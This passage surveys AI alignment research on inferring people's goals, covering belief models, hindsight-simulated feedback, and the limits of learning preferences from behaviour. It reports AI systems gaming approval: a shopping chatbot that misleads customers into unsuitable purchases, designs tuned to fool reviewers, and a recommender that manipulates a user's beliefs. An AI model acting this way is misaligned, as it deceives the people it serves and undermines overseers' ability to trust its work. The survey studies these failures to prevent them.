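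Suppose a developer's model distinguishes a fingertip grasp from a palm grasp, while the person thinks only of "grasped". The developer's model can still represent the person's values by giving both grasps a value of 1. It doesn't matter which grasp the model uses to represent what the person imagined when they saw the fake. But a model with a single feature for "hand at the ball" can't give the real grasp 1 and the fake 0, so it doesn't cover the person's model.

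If a model covers the true one and is also complete, a machine can use it to find the correct values. Because the model covers the true one, at least one of its settings matches both the feedback and the true values of all behaviours. Because the model is complete, all settings that match the feedback give the same values. Any setting that matches the feedback therefore gives the correct values.

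Adding features makes covering easier to achieve but completeness harder. If the evaluator has seen only palm grasps, a model that separates palm grasps from fingertip grasps leaves the value of fingertip grasps undetermined, while a model that treats all grasps as one kind does not. A developer who adds thousands of features to be safe may need far more varied feedback, or extra assumptions about which values are plausible.

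Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. The network turns a video or a program into a long list of numbers. If each thing people care about corresponds to a weighted sum of those numbers, the network's features could cover the person's without anyone having to name them.

A developer would still need two sets of numbers for each behaviour, one for what happened and another for what the person believes happened. Giving the network only the front-camera video might not produce the second set, because a capable network might detect from a shadow that the hand isn't touching the ball. Its features would then describe the fake correctly, and the machine would again wrongly treat the praise as approval of the fake. The network has to reproduce the person's mistakes as well as interpret the scene, and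 being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the other.

### What researchers have tested

Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical and only suggests experiments. Later work has tested a related question, whether feedback depends on what people believe a machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities led to a statistically significant change in which behaviour they preferred.

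Labellers' beliefs about an agent's skill matter because a good plan for a skilled agent can be a bad one for a clumsy agent. Suppose a short path runs along a cliff. A labeller who expects the trained robot to walk perfectly may prefer that path, and the robot may then learn to take it and fall off. In simulations, the researchers set the labellers' beliefs directly, and training usually worked best when those beliefs were close to the theoretical ideal. The human study is good evidence that beliefs affect feedback, but it doesn't test whether a machine can model mistaken beliefs and work out what people want.

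In theory, errors in the belief model need not ruin the result. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses learning from comparisons when the true situation is partly hidden. The method first reconstructs beliefs from an imperfect model, then fits the reward to features of those beliefs. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much errors in the beliefs can add to the error in the reward. This limit is useful if the beliefs are roughly right, but a developer would still have to find out whether they are.

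### Showing people the consequences first

A more practical approach is to correct people's beliefs before asking for their feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, do this by showing evaluators simulated consequences. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the full details of three products, while the customer has to ask about them:

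1. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A simulator, which the researchers call a world model, works out what happens next. In the basic version, a buyer learns whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The evaluator judges the service in the light of this outcome.

If evaluators rate the chatbot right after the conversation, it can earn a better rating by raising their expectations. If they rate it after learning the outcome, a false claim that leads to a bad purchase lowers its rating. The simulator doesn't receive the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

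They also calculate how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If a reward one step later counts for γ times as much, then stopping after N steps changes the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. The calculation assumes that the consequences shown are accurate and that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational.

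The researchers measured whether the chatbot really helped by giving each purchase a score called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, a customer scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the other.

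The researchers trained small Llama models as chatbots and used the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the customer, simulator and evaluator. When one chatbot learned from immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, so at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. When it learned from feedback given with hindsight, the rating was 0.41 but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model was the simulator.

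The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
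| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the usual ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between these chatbots. The evidence is stronger than what most simulated training provides, because real people made the purchases and the benefit was large. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

The feedback used in training also came from Llama instead of people. Liang and colleagues checked Llama's feedback on another ten scenarios, and its preferred store matched the choice of the majority of 30 people every time. This is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match all ten in about one check out of 18.

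Hindsight works best when the consequences appear soon and are easy to recognise. The robot's evaluators could have seen their mistake by watching until the arm lifted and the ball stayed on the table. A security flaw in a program could go unnoticed for years, and a simulation that doesn't include an attack wouldn't reveal it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop in several stages.

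They also report a failure that involves no delay. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and would have learned afterwards, correctly, that it met the requirement. Because the simulation gave no information about products the customer hadn't bought, training gave the chatbot little incentive to mention the cheaper one.

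Showing the customer all three products afterwards would expose the omission, and Liang and colleagues simulated a version with full information. Where that isn't possible, a belief model might help by representing that the customer didn't know about the cheaper dishwasher. The machine could learn from other customers who did find out how much people mind overpaying by $180. The researchers didn't test this combination.

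## Can goals be recovered when the model of the person is wrong?

Every method described so far for inferring goals starts from some account of how people err, such as temptation, short-sighted planning or a false belief about a camera view. These accounts are never exactly right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how a person errs, so a machine can't correct its account just by watching for longer.

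### One habit, three explanations

Suppose a canteen offers an apple or a banana every day, and one customer always takes the apple. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of an apple to her | Value of a banana to her | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes apples and chooses well | 1 | −1 | Takes the fruit worth more to her |
| She likes bananas and always errs | −1 | 1 | Takes the fruit worth less to her |
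| She doesn't care and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the apple whatever it is worth |

All three explanations predict an apple every day with certainty. By Bayes' rule, a machine that starts by giving each a probability of one third will still give each one third after 1,000 days.

In their general proof, Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour, errors included. For any goal, there is a possible planner that ignores the goal and produces exactly what the person does. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner. Watching the customer in other canteens wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

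A machine that doesn't know her goal can't do very well by acting cautiously either. If it hands her an apple and she loves bananas, she gets −1 when she could have had 1, a shortfall of 2. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average, a shortfall of 1 whichever fruit she likes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that this is typical. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall will be at least half of the largest one possible under some goal that it can't rule out.

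### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the goal and the planner together.

Any such program has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, even when she misses a train or burns the toast.

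A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to separate their aims from their errors, which takes extra information. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, but call this a conjecture because nobody can define "sensible" precisely.

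The argument about reversed goals is stronger because it doesn't depend on how complicated human biases are. If the program that correctly explains someone's behaviour is changed by multiplying all her values by −1 and replacing "choose the best" with "choose the worst", it still predicts the same behaviour and is at most a few symbols longer. Preferring short programs therefore can't reliably distinguish what she wants from the opposite.

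The length of a program depends on the programming language, but someone could invent a language that makes the correct explanation very short only if they already knew that explanation. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano raised a related problem in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The machine had to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought this problem was wide open, even though it is much easier than the real one.

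With the table, the machine could imitate the person perfectly, but it would make all the same mistakes. To do better, it has to identify which entries in the table are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair".

He doubts that such a model is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. The problem may not even have a right answer. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf.

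He makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Inferring a goal may work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so Centaur's later success at predicting behaviour in familiar experiments does not answer his objection.

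### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Since the same impossibility result applies to them, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and a developer could build them into a machine.

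This is easy in the fruit example. Suppose the developer assigns a probability of 80 per cent to her liking apples, 19 per cent to habit and 1 per cent to her always choosing the worse fruit. Observing her will never change those figures, because all three explanations fit her choices equally well, but handing her an apple still has an expected value of 0.80 − 0.01, or 0.79. Her behaviour can't prove the assumption, but that hardly matters, because nobody would dispute it.

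A machine that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. If she underestimated the work, she wanted to finish on time. If a machine instead explains her behaviour by a weakness for immediate pleasures, it may infer that she enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again. People have both biases, so a list of known biases isn't enough to determine which one explains her behaviour.

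Asking her what she wants would help, because the machine would then need only the assumption that people's calm statements about what they want are usually true, instead of a complete theory of human error. But Christiano's table already contains her answer to every question, so her answers are more behaviour that the machine still has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say they value, and an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. When someone's statements change in this way, the developer has to decide whether the earlier or the later one counts.

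Biological evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help identify goals that behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his is stronger, and she stays in the game. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. She makes the same move either way, but an observer who could read her reasoning as a program would see different steps. In the first case, the program would estimate her chances from the cards and stay in if they were good. In the second, it would estimate them from Bob's manner and stay in if they were bad.

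This works only if the observer knows which part of the program stands for "chance of winning". The parts of a brain aren't labelled, so researchers would have to find the activity that goes with wanting something, probably by scanning people whose wishes they already knew. Scans might well show that the canteen customer reaches for the apple without comparing the fruit, which would favour habit as the explanation. But researchers could interpret those scans only if they had already established what people want in at least some cases.

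Cognitive science can make some explanations of a person's behaviour much less likely than others. The planners that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use make mistakes because they consider too few moves. Choosing between two pieces of fruit in plain sight takes almost no planning, so on their account a person who loves bananas wouldn't take the apple every day. This reasoning doesn't rule out that the person takes the apple out of habit, which saves effort. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of deriving all human errors from limited computation. They write that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they consider certainly false.

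Psychologists test their theories of error on people whose goals they think they know, such as volunteers playing for money. The theories then depend on the assumption that the volunteers wanted the money, which is plausible but doesn't come from the data. A pattern of error measured in a game also may not apply to choosing a career.

A language model is another possible, very broad source of assumptions. BALI and LIRAS already use one to propose possible goals. A language model trained on human writing will likely assign a much higher probability to a fondness for apples than to a lifelong failure to pick up a banana, because that is how people write about one another. This makes the impossibility result less of a practical obstacle than it was in 2017, when researchers had to write such assumptions by hand.

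The result still holds, because the language model's preference comes from what other people have written, not from the customer's behaviour. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, their writing will differ too. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model might favour whichever explanation is more common in its training data. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers unusual goals, such as collecting the fruit they like least, and measuring how much behaviour the language model needs before it stops inferring the usual ones.

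### Wrong models that do no harm

Once a developer has chosen some assumptions, they will still be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors a machine can tolerate, assuming that it has unlimited data. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the technical name for inferring a reward function from behaviour.)

They first decide when two reward functions are close enough to count as equivalent. One standard is that both have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that both rank all possible policies in the same order. They prove that two reward functions meet the stricter standard only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of these changes:

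- multiplying all rewards by the same positive number
- paying the agent for moving to a better position and charging it the same for moving back, with an adjustment for discounting
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward

By their test, a wrong model is harmless if the real person always behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function.

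In the burger example, suppose the machine uses the Boltzmann formula without a multiplier, but the customer chooses more consistently than the formula predicts, so her values should be multiplied by 2 before it is applied. A burger is worth 3 to her and a salad 2, and she chooses the burger 88 per cent of the time. The machine infers that the burger is worth 2 more than the salad, when the true difference is 1. It overestimates the difference but still ranks the burger above the salad, so the error is harmless by the stricter standard.

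Now suppose she is as consistent as the machine assumes, but the salads are next to the till, which makes her choose as if a salad were worth 2 more. She takes the salad 73 per cent of the time. The machine's model leaves out the effect of the till, so it infers that she prefers salad. This error isn't harmless, because she behaves as the model predicts for someone with a different ranking. The person who always errs is the extreme case, since she behaves like a competent person with the opposite goals.

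Skalse and Abate also show that if such an error would mislead a machine that could see the value a person puts on each action, it will also mislead a machine that sees only the choices that follow from those values.

A model fails the test whether it causes one trivial mistake or a disaster, so a developer can't use the test to judge how much harm a particular error would do.

### How much a small error costs

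Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far an inferred goal can be from the true one when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They represent a goal as one or more numbers, and their machine picks the goal that makes the person's observed actions most probable under its model.

In the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can lead to a very wrong inference about her goal. Suppose a heating dial can turn to any position between 0 (cold) and 1 (hot). A woman likes the room cold but is oddly drawn to positions extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that she rarely sets the dial there, so a model without this quirk describes her almost perfectly. Still, she is more likely to choose any given position in that range than any given position outside it. If a machine using the model sees only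 one setting, and that setting is 1, it will infer that she likes the room hot.

Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this is possible for any set of observations and any model, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a goal becomes stronger, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better shouldn't send her back to vanilla. Under this condition,

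average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence of the person's behaviour from the model

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the goal. The average covers only the situations the person encounters, so errors about other situations don't affect it.

If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of about 0.1 in the goal. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error but lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 29 per cent. A better model of the person lowers the limit, but the actual error could still rise for a while below it, so the result does not strictly support Hong and colleagues' reading that better models of people always lead to better inferences.

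The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues give the example of a nine-square grid where moving up is best when the goal's value is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The limit can also be too loose to use. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they derive this formula:

KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in γ / [(1 − model's γ) × (1 − person's γ)]

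γ is again how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose there are five actions and rewards of up to 3, and the model assumes a γ of 0.98 when the person's true γ is 0.9. The limit is then 1,200. For comparison, the divergence between always taking one of five actions and choosing among them at random is only 1.6. The formula guarantees almost nothing in this case, so the experiments matter more.

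The simplest experiments used grids of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could aim for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and had a 30 per cent chance of slipping in the wrong direction. The machine had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here the machine had to infer where the pad was. In both settings, a small difference between the model and the person produced a small error in the inferred goal.

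For a test with real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed good play would infer the wrong location for the landing pad. As the researchers gradually replaced the system's model of a near-perfect player with the imitation of the real players, the error in the inferred location shrank steadily.

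This is good evidence that small errors in the model don't usually ruin inference, but the test was easy. The machine had to infer only one number, and its model improved by moving in a straight line towards the correct model. Psychologists improving a theory don't know the correct theory, and they may fix one bias while making another worse. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify the true goal if the model were right, so their result doesn't conflict with the one about apples and bananas, where a reversed goal fits perfectly.

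### Learning the errors from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a list of biases altogether. They trained a network to act as the planner, so that it would learn from examples how a person turns goals into actions. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions separately:

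1. **Some goals are known.** The network learned the person's way of planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.
2. **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learned to imitate simulated agents that planned perfectly. It then adjusted its planning and its estimate of the rewards together, to fit the behaviour in 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

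The tasks were 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The simulated people included the naive and sophisticated planners from the doughnut example, and short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident planners. The researchers simulated each kind with and without random errors. They then had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what share of the best possible true reward it collected.

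| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns, some goals known | Network learns, no goals known | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Naive, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
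| Average of all twelve kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one, but Shah and colleagues are cautious because a network is only an approximate planner. When the simulated person was optimal, the exact planner recovered rewards worth 98 per cent, about ten points more than either learning method. It also did better than both when the person had a bias but made no random errors, even though its assumption was then wrong. When the person did make random errors, it often failed badly. Few developers can be sure that people are nearly consistent, but one who is sure might do best with a simple model and an exact calculation.

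The most instructive result came from leaving out the initial training on perfect planners. The network then adjusted planning and rewards together from a random start, and the inferred rewards were almost worthless, collecting 3 per cent of what was possible. Yet this version was better at predicting behaviour. In new mazes with the same rewards, it predicted an optimal person's moves 72 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the version with the initial training. The exact planner, which recovered the rewards almost perfectly, managed 26 per cent. (Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all these figures.)

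This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a working program. A developer who chose the system that best predicted people's behavior would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring what they wanted.

### When mistakes reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They used only simulated people because nobody can directly check an inference about a real person's reward function, and asking the person would mean trusting that her report was unbiased.

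Their clearest example is a driver who has to merge between two other cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges normally if she doesn't mind going slowly, but if she cares enough about speed, she swerves off the road to overtake. She drives worse than the first driver, but an observer can learn much more about what she wants from watching her.

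The machine started by treating four possible goals as equally likely and was given the driver's correct planning horizon. The second column below shows the typical probability it assigned to the true goal, which I converted from the researchers' scores. The third column comes from a different inference method and shows how well a car drove when it pursued the inferred goal.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true goal | Normalised return from the inferred goal |
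|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

The machine learned nothing from the driver who planned best, since it had started at 25 per cent. The final driving differed less, because a car can often drive well with only a rough estimate of the goal.

Chan and colleagues also found the effect outside driving, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible goals, where they simulated eight kinds of irrationality at many strengths. With enough behaviour to learn from, every kind except a simplified version of prospect theory was more informative than perfect rationality when set to its best strength. At other strengths, especially extreme ones, irrational behaviour was often less informative.

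All this depends on the machine having the right model of the person. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality for people who had some other bias, its inferences could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its starting probabilities. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for her to consider. The machine inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

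An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. A machine that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps and one that discounts the future too steeply, was better than leaving short-sightedness out. This fits the findings of Hong and colleagues, since getting the strength of a bias slightly wrong is usually a small error, while leaving out a strong bias is a large one. But a machine still needs a precise model to do better with a biased person than it could with a perfectly rational one.

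Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when showing a robot what they want, so that their behaviour reveals more about their goals. They note that this would need studies with real people. Someone pretending to be short-sighted may not behave like the simulated planner, and the robot would then need an accurate model of how people pretend.

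## Would an accurate model of people make the trained system aligned?

Even if a developer solved these problems and had a model that perfectly predicted people's choices, ratings and changes of mind, the developer would still have to decide what the trained system should do with the predictions. The system could use them to serve people or to find out how much people will put up with.

### The lower offer to cheerful people

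The proposers in the Ultimatum Game experiment learned to offer a responder in a good mood 40 per cent instead of half. Nobandegani and colleagues call this rational adaptation and present the experiment as a way for machines to learn about fairness. But by "rational" they mean maximising the proposer's average reward, and by that standard a proposer should offer less to people who are less likely to object.

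A more accurate model of the responder would only bring the proposer closer to the offer that pays it best. Training on real cheerful people would probably teach the proposer the same thing, so the problem is the objective, not the use of a model.

To see this, suppose the proposer also cares about the responder's money, valuing it at w times its own:

score of an offer = chance of acceptance × (share kept + w × share offered)

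In the earlier invented example, a cheerful responder has a 95 per cent chance of accepting an offer of 40 per cent. Suppose the responder also always accepts an offer of half or more.

| w | Score for offering 40% | Score for offering 50% | Score for offering 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The responder behaves the same way in both rows, but the best offer changes, so the developer can't find the right value of w by studying responders more closely.

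RLHF rewards a system for people's approval rather than for its own profit. That goal is closer to serving people, but they can approve of things that don't benefit them. Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, and it pleased its simulated customers even though most of them bought something unsuitable. Replacing those ratings with a perfect model of them would have produced the same chatbot.

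### Work that people can't judge

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that what people want on reflection differs from what they approve of with limited time and information. A model of human judgement captures only what people approve of under those limits.

They imagine an AI system that designs public transport for a new city. Reviewers first try it on made-up cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. If the system knows only about transport, this is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good. If it also knows how reviewers judge, the designs may look good because it has learned what reviewers like.

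Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system can make bad designs so convincing that reviewers approve 80 per cent of them, the share of approved designs that are good falls to 53 per cent.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out the human model doesn't remove the problem. Developers will fix a system whose designs look bad, and over many versions this favours designs that fool the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions rather than throughout training.

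Cognitive models can do more than copy people's verdicts. Lang and Forré's belief models separate what a person wants from what she mistakenly thinks she saw, and a resource-rational model can simulate someone who thinks for longer. But to check a simulation of someone who studies a transport plan for a year, a real person would have to study it for a year, and thinking longer won't reveal unstable ground under a tunnel. For work that people can't judge, a cognitive model may help locate likely mistakes, but a favourable rating from it shouldn't count as proof that the work is sound. For the transport plan, measured journey times would be better evidence.

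### Biases that people would disown

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) is a roadmap for using brain and cognitive science to make AI safer. It acknowledges that people go to war, favour their own group and fall for tricks that exploit their mental shortcuts, and that a straightforward copy of the human mind would reproduce these flaws. It adds that choosing an exemplary person to copy, such as Gandhi, would raise philosophical problems of its own. It proposes copying only selected abilities, including robust perception, cooperation and understanding other minds.

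Making that selection requires moral judgement. Most people would disown a preference for their own race when hiring, but many parents would defend spending more on their own children than on strangers. A model of behaviour might represent both as extra weight on people close to the decision-maker. A developer can delete a bias, such as the preference for the left-hand kidney patient, from an explicit model, but first has to decide that it is a bias.

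Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, hope that resource rationality can help with this decision. If errors come from limited thinking, a machine can give more weight to choices people made after longer deliberation. They think this may also avoid the problem of unrecoverable goals, though Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that limited computation explains all human error. The approach should work well for hasty mistakes, but it helps less with a prejudice someone still holds after considering it for years.

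### Whose judgement the model copies

A model can also represent the wrong people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews the evidence on language models that answer surveys in place of people. Argyle and colleagues reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys by giving a model demographic descriptions. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers can misrepresent how opinions vary across a population and its subgroups. Santurkar and colleagues found that models' answers match the opinions of some groups better than those of others.

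Pooling the judgements of real people has its own problems. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose six labellers rank three answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4. The reward model will therefore favour B, although six of the ten labellers prefer A.

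That may be a reasonable compromise, but few developers choose it deliberately. In other cases, the majority's ratings outweigh those of the people who would be harmed. If most labellers don't notice a slur, a system trained on their pooled ratings may learn to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the output affects most.

Cognitive models make this easier because a developer can fit one to each person, as Cousins and colleagues did for the kidney decisions, and then state openly how much weight each person gets. The developer still needs enough data from the minority, and people may disagree about the weights.

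### Manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict people's mistakes can also predict which of its own actions they will overlook.

An accurate model of people also makes bugs more dangerous. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective. A system built to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while a system with an accurate model of what people want might pursue the opposite of what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant would therefore like more research on useful systems that don't model people.

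They admitted that this is difficult. A transport system is for people, so even specifying the task takes some knowledge of them. They also expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to learn about people than one trained in a computer-generated world. Developers have since trained their leading systems on enormous amounts of human text. Adding an explicit cognitive model to such a system probably increases the risk less than adding one to a system that knew nothing about people.

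Developers could also use the cognitive model only during training and leave it out of the released system. This would keep the model out of reach, but the system would retain what it had learned from it. For example, a proposer trained on simulated cheerful responders still offers 40 per cent after the responders are removed.

### Preferences that the system can change

In the examples so far, people want the same things before and after dealing with the machine. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its framework, a person's evaluation of an action depends on her current state of mind, which the machine's actions can change.

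One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it also turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at 100. Showing him three therefore totals −100 + 100 + 100, or 100, while doing nothing scores 0. A system that adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them will convert him, and will gain more from it the longer they interact.

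Suppose the developer trains this system on a simulated Bob. If the simulated Bob's preferences never change, three conspiracy theories score −300, and the system learns to leave him alone. If the developer improves the simulation so that Bob can change his mind as the real Bob does, the system learns to convert him. The more accurate cognitive model produces the worse result by Bob's original standards. The simpler model isn't safe either, because the system could accidentally change the real Bob through something that is harmless in the model.

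Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the start of treatment and then encourages the patient's unhealthy habits of thought.

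"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Some of the definitions reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. Having the system plan over a shorter period removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

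We can't tell from the numbers alone which definition is right. If Bob dislikes piano practice at first and later loves it, his scores could be the same, but most people would approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose controlling the influence itself. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, all of which can change through interaction. Even asking about preferences can affect the answers. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the probabilities are the same.

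Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to allow only changes that people would endorse on reflection, and to limit manipulation. A cognitive model would be very useful for this, since a developer can't limit an influence without being able to predict it. But a company that wanted to exert more influence could use the same predictions.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a machine should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that preferences come from people's values and reasons, and that a score for each outcome leaves out much of those values and reasons. They give the example of a woman choosing between a democratic country where she may fall into poverty and a richer country without political freedom. She may have no preference between them without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, a small bonus for moving should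 decide it, but it may not.

How people compare answers also depends on the question they are asked. They might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, yet think on balance that it shouldn't write them. Labellers often judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, which isn't the same as saying what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already trains systems to meet standards for a role, although its developers usually describe it as learning preferences.

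They would make this explicit by having the people a system affects agree on standards for its role, and having developers align the system with those standards. A good assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user values and help with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best.

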